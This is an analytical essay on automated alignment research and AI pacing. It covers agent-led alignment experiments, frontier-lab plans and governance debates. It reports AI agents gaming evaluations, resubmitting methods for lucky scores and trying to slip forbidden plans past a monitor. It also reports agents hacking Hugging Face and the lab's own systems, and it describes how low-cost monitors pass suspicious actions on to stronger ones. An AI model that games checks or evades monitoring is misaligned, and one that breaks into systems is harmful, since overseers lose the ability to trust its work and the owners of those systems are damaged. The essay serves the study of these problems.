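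Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. The score on each was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the new training closed, so a model that went from 40% to 70% would score 50%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which drops sharply when a method does badly on any one benchmark. If a method scored 80%, 80% and 10% on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 57% but the geometric mean only 40%. If it made no progress on one benchmark, its overall score would be zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

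The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better in nearly all comparisons on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations to see whether it misbehaves.

In a smaller test, the most interesting one for single-lab plans, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker system had helped align a stronger one, as bootstrapping requires. But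 Sonnet was trying to do well on the same audit that measured its success, and a model can pass that audit while failing in ways it doesn't cover.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience in AI safety on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities.

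This comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The strongest researchers at the leading companies might also have done better. But cheap repetition is an advantage of automation. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

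Starting from a human's idea didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that began that way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. People still directed the work by deciding which ten failures mattered, choosing the benchmarks and setting the rules. The agents then searched for whatever scored well.

An earlier project at Anthropic had reached a similar result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Jan Leike, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a problem Leike worked on at OpenAI. The paper describes a shortage of people as the bottleneck in alignment research, which was one of the original reasons for bootstrapping.

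### Research that no benchmark can score

All these results depend on somebody already knowing how to measure the failure. A version of the August study on Anthropic's alignment blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's claim covers only "well-characterized" failures. The most worrying failures may be new, or too rare for any benchmark to catch. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

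*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why research that is hard to judge could go wrong without anyone noticing. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones tend to be those that reviewers miss. An AI system's mistakes may not look like a human's, and its arguments may be too hard for people to follow. Systems with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes. Even if most of the individual results were right, a company could combine them into a safety assessment that was far too confident.

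The August study partly had this last problem, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, checked the code beforehand and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent imitated the format of the tests, and in eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer, with some overlap between the groups. No method from these 39 attempts became one of the study's reported results. But the 2.4% includes only what the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

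In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what safe automation would need. People must be able to evaluate the research, either by judging the output or by having good reason to trust the process that produced it. They also need enough resources to do the work and a way to deal with scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. Carlsmith thinks automated researchers could start with experiments that improve evaluation methods, including scalable oversight and ways to detect schemers.

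Chen and colleagues have made a good start on the first condition, though only for problems with a clear score. Their study provides little evidence about scheming, since the agents' cheating was mostly clumsy. Their experiments were cheap, but a company still has to decide how much of its AI labour to devote to alignment, so the technical plan faces the same problem that caused the Superalignment team to fail.

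### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 both companies published figures on AI's part in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an automation index, which estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The paper also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and where computing power goes.

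OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every working day of their own. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

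The word "intern" fits because over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. People still set the research priorities. The figures therefore do not show that either company has handed over its research, and the share of work done by AI is not the same as the gain in speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only about a third faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic had already found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

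But AI can also speed up work that people lead. The evaluation organisation METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

Outside checks like this matter because the companies' own evidence can be poor. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the published evidence.

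### Who divides the computing power

If someone replaced the deception benchmarks in Chen's experiment with programming benchmarks, the same agents could search for ways to make a model better at programming, using the same chips and most of the same software. OpenAI describes its goal as a researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment. How much a company's automated researchers do for safety therefore depends heavily on who assigns their tasks.

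Even if a company split its computing power equally between alignment and capabilities research, alignment might not keep up. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If a capabilities experiment takes an hour and an alignment experiment takes a day, the same computing power can run 24 capabilities experiments for every alignment experiment. A company that wanted both to advance at the same pace would therefore have to favour alignment deliberately.

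Anthropic has published the closest thing to a split of AI-driven research between safety and other work. It estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing power during the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research of all kinds took about 12%. The figures don't show how much of the AI-driven research was for safety. If safety's share of that research was also 6%, automated safety research would have used about 0.7% of the total.

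Six per cent is far more than the 0.1% of AI labour that Ajeya Cotra feared and well under the 20% that OpenAI once promised, although OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring different things. The figure covers a single week, which is weak evidence about a whole year, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Still, it is the kind of number Cotra said the companies never gave. If they all published it every quarter, outsiders could see whether the share rose as the systems became more dangerous.

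OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in September that the company had moved 5 to 10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. OpenAI has not reported the total share it now devotes to safety, and outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing the share before the move.

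OpenAI's report also includes a clear example of why restricting one project may not slow a company down. In August, OpenAI put tighter security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%. Other models got 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI reasonably concludes that discussions about pace should cover where restricted computing power goes.

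### From one company's pause to a call for pacing

OpenAI imposed its restrictions after an accident in July, when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, after discovering the compromise of its own systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but continued other research. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing required. Anthropic saw no need that month for a pause of its own.

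By then the companies had started talking about slowing down together. In June Anthropic had called for a way to slow or pause frontier development that other parties could verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that Anthropic said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the proposal had few specifics, and one mathematician interviewed for the article didn't believe Anthropic wanted to slow down at all.

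The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project interprets pacing as controlling when systems above a given level of capability arrive. One commentator, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to it unless somebody can turn the engine off.

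In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, because he thought a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

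1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, working inside it, much the same access as employees. They check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

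The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the first step and said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027 over safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules a few days earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

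Governments were less keen. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, however, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

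### Fourteen days

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, shortly after Anthropic's stock market listing. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

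Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

The second measure helps a little with the allocation problem. It exempts alignment, safety and security work, so for two weeks Anthropic's best new automated researcher can work on these but not on its own successor. That is enough time for seven of Chen's 48-hour runs in sequence, and far more in parallel. This could be quite useful for failures that have a quick benchmark, but would be much less useful for those that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

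Amodei himself recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the gap between that and 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, whereas six waits of the recommended length would total 360 to 540. Even these totals overstate the slowdown, since Anthropic can continue capabilities research during each wait as long as it uses older models.

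Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects on more practical grounds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company itself draws the line between safety and capabilities. That line is often blurry. Research into why a model gives up on long tasks could help its overseers, but it could also produce a model that finishes them. The delay also wasn't entirely new, because Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it was postponing a training run by more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay harder to dismiss as an invention, since a false statement in a prospectus is a legal risk, but it doesn't show how long Anthropic would have waited anyway.

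Embedded evaluators could help settle such questions if they could see the training schedule and the records of who used which model for what. METR has begun this work at Anthropic. But Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their trade secrets. Those secrets may include the research plans an evaluator would need to see.

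### Who can enforce it

| Measure | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody; it asks for help in developing the tools |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI, which also decides when to resume |
| Embedded evaluators | The companies, which grant the access; the evaluators can check and report |
| Limits agreed between companies | The companies, with government help where the law gets in the way |
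| Agreements between countries | Each government over its own companies, but no one over the governments |
| White House accord | Nobody in law; Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic |
| The law that Amodei proposes | A public authority, if Congress passes it |

Only such a law, or a government carrying out an international agreement, would let an outsider stop a company against its will. HeadTopics reports that Amodei wants the government to have the power to block both releases and internal training that pose unacceptable risks. The government seems unlikely to use its existing powers for this. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no US statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capabilities, so an agency would have to stretch laws written for other emergencies.

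Voluntary measures can still have some effect. A company that has publicly promised to let evaluators in will find it embarrassing to throw them out. Amodei also relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which job candidates tell rival companies which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join Anthropic, and the rivals copy those practices. This may well work for visible practices that put a company at little disadvantage. A long delay isn't visible and puts a company at a large disadvantage, which grows if rivals don't delay too.

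### Concession or original plan

Critics of single-lab plans can fairly say that the companies now agree with them about competition. Amodei's second and third steps concern what one company can't do by itself. His argument also seems to rule out relying on better alignment techniques alone, because he thinks capabilities could advance faster than the techniques unless companies coordinate. He wrote this seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

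Defenders can answer that nobody has changed position, and that the companies asked for time once they had the evidence they were waiting for. In 2023 Leike said that if alignment fell behind, the leading companies should come together and perhaps slow down. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models weren't capable enough to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Defenders can argue that an extra month is more useful now, because models cheat and deceive in ways researchers can study, and agents can do some of the research.

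The timing supports the defenders, at least for the people involved. But a company that had planned to ask for delay would presumably have worked out in advance what evidence would be enough, who would judge it, and how rivals could stop together without breaking competition law. In July 2026 the signatories of the letter were still asking for somebody to develop the tools. OpenAI paused because of its agents' break-in, which it discovered only afterwards. The intention to seek delay may have been there from the start, but the means were missing, which was much of the critics' complaint.

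The concession is also narrow. Pacing allows more time to decide whose values a model should follow, but it doesn't give people a vote on that or protect them from the few companies that already have the strongest models. Some critics of Amodei's proposals see them as a way to shut out smaller competitors, and rules that are expensive to follow could have that effect even if he doesn't intend it.

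## Google DeepMind's 2025 plan and the defence of a narrow technical focus

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic asked for help with problems that no single developer could solve. Google DeepMind had admitted much the same a year earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company intends to keep AGI from causing "severe harm", meaning harm that would significantly damage humanity. It also lists the problems it doesn't try to solve and gives reasons for leaving them out. OpenAI's 2022 plan gave no such reasons, so Google DeepMind's is a better test of the case for a narrow technical focus.

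### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks mainly by who, if anyone, intends harm, because that largely determines the remedy. For example, the defences against a hostile user are similar whether he wants to attack a power station or a bank.

| Area | What happens | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
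| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | It gives answers that pass human checks although it "knows" they are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | No |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it | Humanity gradually loses control as AI takes over political and economic decisions | No |

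"Knows" is used broadly here. A system knows something if researchers could in principle find it in the model or its training, even if the system could never put it into words. A model that marks down loan applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, because some part of it responds to the applicant's group. A model that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it where the user was.

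The plan against misuse starts with testing whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts access and protects the weights. Testers then try to get past these defences.

Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. First, it tries to train the model well, using amplified oversight, its version of scalable oversight. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judges. In case this fails, the company also treats the model like an employee who may be working against it. It limits the model's permissions, logs what it does, and has a monitor that needs little compute pass suspicious actions to a more capable one. Google DeepMind regards automated alignment research as a way to speed up this work, whereas OpenAI made it the main goal.

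The definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intends, so neither covers a coup by the developer's own leaders. If those leaders train a hidden loyalty into a model, the model is doing what its developer wants, and no user is defying the developer. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas don't cover everything, and they want few people to be able to access a model's weights on their own. That restriction would hinder a rogue engineer more than the executives who decide who gets access.

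### Why the plan leaves two areas out

Mistakes involve no adversary. Testing and other ordinary safety engineering already make it very unlikely that a human error will cause harm on this scale, and Shah and colleagues expect the same methods to work on AI errors. They see two likely exceptions. An AI scientist might invent something terrible without realising it, and armed forces might use unreliable AI because they fear falling behind. They suggest keeping AI out of decisions with extreme stakes, having a separate system check each action, and introducing new systems in stages. These suggestions seem reasonable, but the military exception comes from competitive pressure, which the plan doesn't address.

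Google DeepMind's 2025 plan leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions, and each may need its own solution. Even agreeing on what counts as a solution may take political debate. The plan's examples include AI companions that distract people from more genuine pursuits, surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent, and a society in which everyone relies on the same assistant for moral decisions. No developer could fix all of these problems, and it would be alarming if one claimed it could.

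But they make the doubtful assumption that structural harms develop slowly enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. Elsewhere they find it plausible that AI will automate research and set off runaway acceleration, leaving very little time to notice new problems and react. They propose to keep up by giving AI more of the technical safety work. A parliament can't speed up a public debate in the same way, so the time they count on for structural risks could disappear.

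### What the plan assumes about everyone else

Most of the plan's stated assumptions are about technology. Shah and colleagues see no barrier that would stop AI at human level, and they think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. They also expect progress to be roughly continuous, without big jumps in ability unless developers use much more computing power or do much more research. They therefore prefer safety methods that a company could quickly add to its current training.

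Google DeepMind also makes clear that its 2025 plan depends on other companies. If one developer guards against misuse and another doesn't, an attacker can switch to the less secure system. If an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may achieve little. Google DeepMind calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, and says that society should decide how much harm counts as severe.

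Google DeepMind's 2025 plan doesn't overclaim, but it doesn't say who should do the non-technical work either, beyond expressing the hope that it will help build a consensus on standards. Google DeepMind's chief executive has since suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators, and by September 2026 the company was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety. Both developments concern competition between developers, and neither gives anyone responsibility for structural risk.

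### Keeping a solvable problem separate

Paul Christiano defined intent alignment in 2018 to separate getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. By his definition, an assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper, welcomed the definition at the time because it separated a system's motivation from its competence. He thought that a system trying to help might make mistakes but seemed much less likely to cause human extinction.

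The 2025 plan adds a practical reason for the separation. According to Shah and colleagues, researchers can judge whether a model is misaligned on particular inputs by examining the model itself, but for the other three areas they also have to look at how and where people use it. A laboratory can therefore experiment on alignment without first reforming an industry, though Shah and colleagues don't know whether their methods will work.

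This is a good reason to study alignment separately, but it doesn't make alignment more important than the problems outside the definition. One early critic worried that classing some urgent problems as "competence", such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI, would make them seem less pressing. Christiano had written that broader definitions included much less urgent problems. He replied that he shouldn't have put it that way, because a definition shouldn't settle research priorities, though he still found it useful to discuss the problems separately. A company can use his definition to explain what its alignment team does, but it needs a different argument for putting that team's work first.

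### Necessary, whatever else is done

One such argument is that everything else depends on alignment. Two governments, for example, can't keep an agreement about machines that neither controls. Jan Leike told 80,000 Hours that solving the core technical problems was critically important.

In a more positive version of the argument, Shah and colleagues say that techniques for training a model to meet any chosen standard would let regulators set standards that are hard to write as exact rules. For example, a law against models misleading elderly customers is useful only if developers know how to train a model to comply.

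This argument is convincing if somebody is going to build very powerful AI. Krueger, who described alignment as leading to concentrated power or anarchy, also thinks that people may have to do without AI to a significant extent for a long time, and should start preparing now. A society that did this wouldn't need to solve alignment first. Most people in the industry would call that unrealistic, and they may be right, but then the argument depends on a prediction about what governments and companies will agree to, as well as on how AI works.

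Even if alignment is necessary, it doesn't follow that the next researcher should work on it. A hospital needs both surgeons and clean water, and it should spend more on whichever is in shorter supply.

### Dividing the work

The interview with Leike also contains a simple case for specialisation. Leike agreed with Rob Wiblin's remark that he had to concentrate on the technical work while OpenAI's governance staff and the Senate did their parts. An expert on the inside of neural networks is probably not the best person to negotiate a treaty, and might do harm by trying.

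This works well if the parts are separate. At the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger asked whether anyone could design a safe laboratory for dangerous pathogens without expertise in human error. An engineer might design a perfect airlock and leave staff behaviour to someone else, and tired staff might then prop the door open. The engineer doesn't have to become a psychologist, but does need to talk to whoever is responsible for staff behaviour before the laboratory is built.

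Krueger thinks that nearly all technical safety work concentrates on AI systems themselves, and that much more of it should support governance. He adds that AI ethics researchers have relevant expertise, which hardly anyone in the safety community understands. The signatories of the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter also wanted technical work that supports governance, because governments would need new tools to pace AI development. A specialist who builds a tool for checking another company's training runs is also doing narrow technical work, but on a problem that single-lab plans mostly leave out. So the case for specialisation supports technical research in general, but doesn't show that a company's technical staff should concentrate on its own models.

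### Planning for no extra time

Another reason Leike didn't rely on governance was that he thought coordination might fail. In his interview with 80,000 Hours he imagined OpenAI deciding not to train a more capable model. Its competitors might carry on, so someone would have to persuade the five leading companies to stop. New start-ups would then appear. Chips would keep improving, making it cheaper every year to train a model more capable than any before it. The chip makers would therefore have to slow down too, and then the companies that develop chipmaking machines, so it isn't easy even to work out who would need to agree.

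Leike thought people could achieve a great deal if they became frightened enough. But he said of the coordination problem, "I don't want to assume it's being solved", and he wanted to solve alignment even without extra time. Wiblin suggested comparing how hard it would be to slow AI down by 1% with how hard it would be to speed up alignment research by 1%. Leike's team had only about 20 people, and both men thought doubling the work on alignment would be easier than doubling the time available.

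This is sound advice for an alignment team, because a technical plan that fails unless a treaty arrives on schedule is a bad plan. But it is incomplete as a guide for a whole company, which should prepare for a treaty not arriving in time and still want one.

Relative costs have also changed since 2023. Anthropic's automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, which makes some kinds of alignment research much easier to speed up. But companies can also automate capabilities research, which may leave less time for the additional alignment work.

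### How far the word "safety" can stretch

Lazar and Nelson, who called the technical agenda inadequate, also want AI safety to cover risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. The safety engineers Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues oppose this broader scope in *Risk of What?* (2025), a draft from the University of York. They take such harms seriously but doubt that safety engineering can deal with them.

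Fearnley and colleagues work in system safety, a method for reducing the risk of harm to an acceptable level. Engineers work out what could go wrong, estimate how likely and severe each harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They can do this for a boiler because they know roughly how boilers explode and how often. The erosion of democracy is much harder to assess because it happens slowly, depends on politics and culture as well as technology, and doesn't show up in tests of a model's answers. Fearnley and colleagues also worry that "safety" will come to mean avoiding anything bad. They quote a journalist who compared this to making America's workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries.

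The York group would, however, extend the field beyond physical injury to include psychological harm. It cites cases such as a chatbot that answered a factual question by telling the user to die. Researchers already have ways to assess mental distress, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as physical or psychological. The group shows how the method could work with a bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If the event is abusive output from a chatbot, one cause might be poor monitoring and one consequence might be serious distress. Engineers then look for barriers on both sides, such as adversarial testing before the event and limits on chatbot use after it.

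This argument is a good defence of a profession, and it could explain why Google DeepMind's safety engineers don't try to assess the future of democracy. But it supports the company's plan less than it seems to. Fearnley and colleagues say that engineers can't tell from an AI system's data or algorithms alone whether it is safe, because safety also depends on its users and surroundings. They want a short list of harms, but they would look well beyond the model for the causes.

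One of their examples also shows how psychological harm and structural risk can overlap. Dora is a voice assistant that holds clinical conversations with patients by telephone, and a study considered its use across Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, doctors may face only difficult ones and burn out faster. This could happen even if Dora handled every call perfectly, because the cause is how the hospital divides the work. That looks like a structural risk on a small scale, and engineers could study it in one hospital. Some of the problems Google DeepMind set aside might also be manageable if broken into smaller pieces.

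### Who gets the results

Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web scenario, argued in 2024 that no advance in alignment or technical safety is safe in itself, because it can help or harm depending on who uses it. An obedient model can write code for someone building a dangerous AI system, and a truthful one can answer that person's questions. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers see what they have built, and so build the next model faster.

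He added that progress on alignment almost always brings powerful AI closer, because companies quickly use it to improve their products and their own programming tools. He didn't conclude that alignment research is bad. Faster progress can sometimes be safer, for example if a delay would let computer chips pile up for a later, more dangerous system to use all at once. Krueger is much more worried about the jump in speed if AI systems take over research decisions. People at AI companies now take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, while an AI system might take milliseconds. He thinks the responsible choice is to keep people involved, which will become extremely expensive.

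Critch wanted researchers to picture explicitly who will use their work, and the discussion that followed shows why this matters. One reader thought demonstrations of AI's dangers were almost always helpful, citing a project that showed how to remove a model's safeguards. Another pointed out that the same research would have served as an instruction manual if a disreputable company had been the only one to see it.

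The most direct reply came from the reader who said he would describe a catastrophe caused by an obedient AI as successful alignment followed by something else going wrong. He argued that Critch's conclusion depended on particular beliefs about AI. If AI with the wrong goals is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, research on obedience helps on average, even if it also speeds up AI development. Someone can then reasonably do this research without working out how every result will be used.

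Another reply defined the technical problem more broadly. It held that if a well-meaning person accidentally destroys the world with the help of a powerful, obedient AI, the AI lacked wisdom it should have supplied, and its makers failed at the technical problem. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. But the claim that obedience research helps on average is empirical, and supporting it requires at least a rough estimate of how companies and governments will use the results. Critch is therefore right that researchers need some picture of society, though it may still give them reason to do the research he warns about.

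### The ditch of danger

Krueger has a more specific reason to expect side effects, which he calls the ditch of danger. Companies have little reason to use a badly aligned system because it doesn't do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge long before anyone has good reason to trust it. Some invented figures show how this could raise the danger before lowering it:

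| Alignment | Chance of disaster if deployed | Chance that a company deploys it | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Partial | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Very good | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% |

Partial alignment makes the system five times safer in use but makes the world 18 times more dangerous. If companies were certain to deploy any system more reliable than the partly aligned one, the chance of disaster in use would have to fall below 0.1% before the world was safer than at the start.

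The incentive arises because most of the risk falls on other people. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is about 8,000. But the owner's risk of death is only one in a million, which many people would accept for much less than a billion dollars. If thousands of companies have such systems, the small risks add up.

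Leike offered a partial answer when he told 80,000 Hours that nobody would be excited to deploy a system they knew was misaligned and wanted to take over the world. He thought much of the danger came from not knowing how aligned a system was. If so, better measurement could help by showing companies which systems not to use. But it wouldn't deter the owner in Krueger's example, who knows exactly what the risk is and takes it anyway.

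### Multiplying the chances

A simple calculation shows how much the deployment effect matters to the case for technical work. Suppose a good outcome requires companies to solve alignment and society then to govern aligned AI well. If the first has a 0.5 chance of happening, and the second has a 0.4 chance if the first happens, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

| | Alignment succeeds | Governance then succeeds | Good outcome |
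|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Better alignment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Better alignment, but faster deployment | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Better alignment that also helps governance | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Better governance only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If nothing else changes, the technical work adds four percentage points. If it leads companies to deploy AI sooner, leaving regulators less time to prepare, the gain shrinks to one point. The work becomes harmful on balance only if the chance of good governance falls below one third, since 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.20. This gives some support to a narrow focus, because the side effect has to be fairly large to cancel the benefit.

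The bottom row is less favourable to a narrow technical focus. An extra ten points for governance is worth slightly more than an extra ten for alignment, because governance starts from the lower figure. Which is the better investment depends on the resources each would take, and the figures don't show that.

The calculation also depends on alignment being strictly necessary. Suppose that when alignment fails, governments have a one-in-ten chance of noticing and stopping anyone from deploying the system. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 at the start. With better alignment and faster deployment it is 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.1, which is also 0.25. The technical work brings no net gain, because there are fewer failures for governments to catch.

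### Does better alignment speed up deployment?

Some of the best evidence comes from Leike himself, who told 80,000 Hours that he considered training on human feedback the biggest success in technical AI safety, partly because it had so much commercial impact. The training added few new skills, but it got the model to use its existing skills to do what people asked. He expected alignment to remain commercially valuable, since customers choosing between two equally powerful systems will want the one better aligned with them.

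OpenAI had GPT-4 for eight months before releasing it, and spent some of that time testing the model and improving its alignment. If that work had gone faster, OpenAI might well have released it sooner. A listener also told Leike that ChatGPT had probably sped up AI research by drawing people into the field. Leike thought it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later, though he expected that the public would eventually have discovered how good language models had become.

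These cases support a link between alignment and deployment, but they don't settle how that link affects governance. Leike was also happy about how much ChatGPT had advanced the public conversation about AI's risks. Without a product that millions of people could try, governments might have started thinking about regulation later. A release can leave regulators less time to act while giving them more reason to, and it isn't obvious which effect matters more.

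Systems that behaved badly also provide some evidence. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, which fits the claim that companies hold back systems they can see are unsafe, but the pause came too late to prevent the attack.

Better alignment can also make governance harder by increasing the risk of misuse. If the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe is real, it would lower the second number in the calculation even if companies didn't deploy their systems any sooner.

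Nobody has measured these effects, and the fall from 0.4 to 0.35 is only an illustration. The effects probably differ between kinds of technical work. Research that makes a model more helpful gives its developer a reason to release it sooner, while a test that reveals hidden misbehaviour can give the developer a reason to wait. An outside evaluator could use the same test. Google DeepMind's plan includes tests of this kind, along with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Both would help governance most if someone outside the company could see the results and had the power to act on them.
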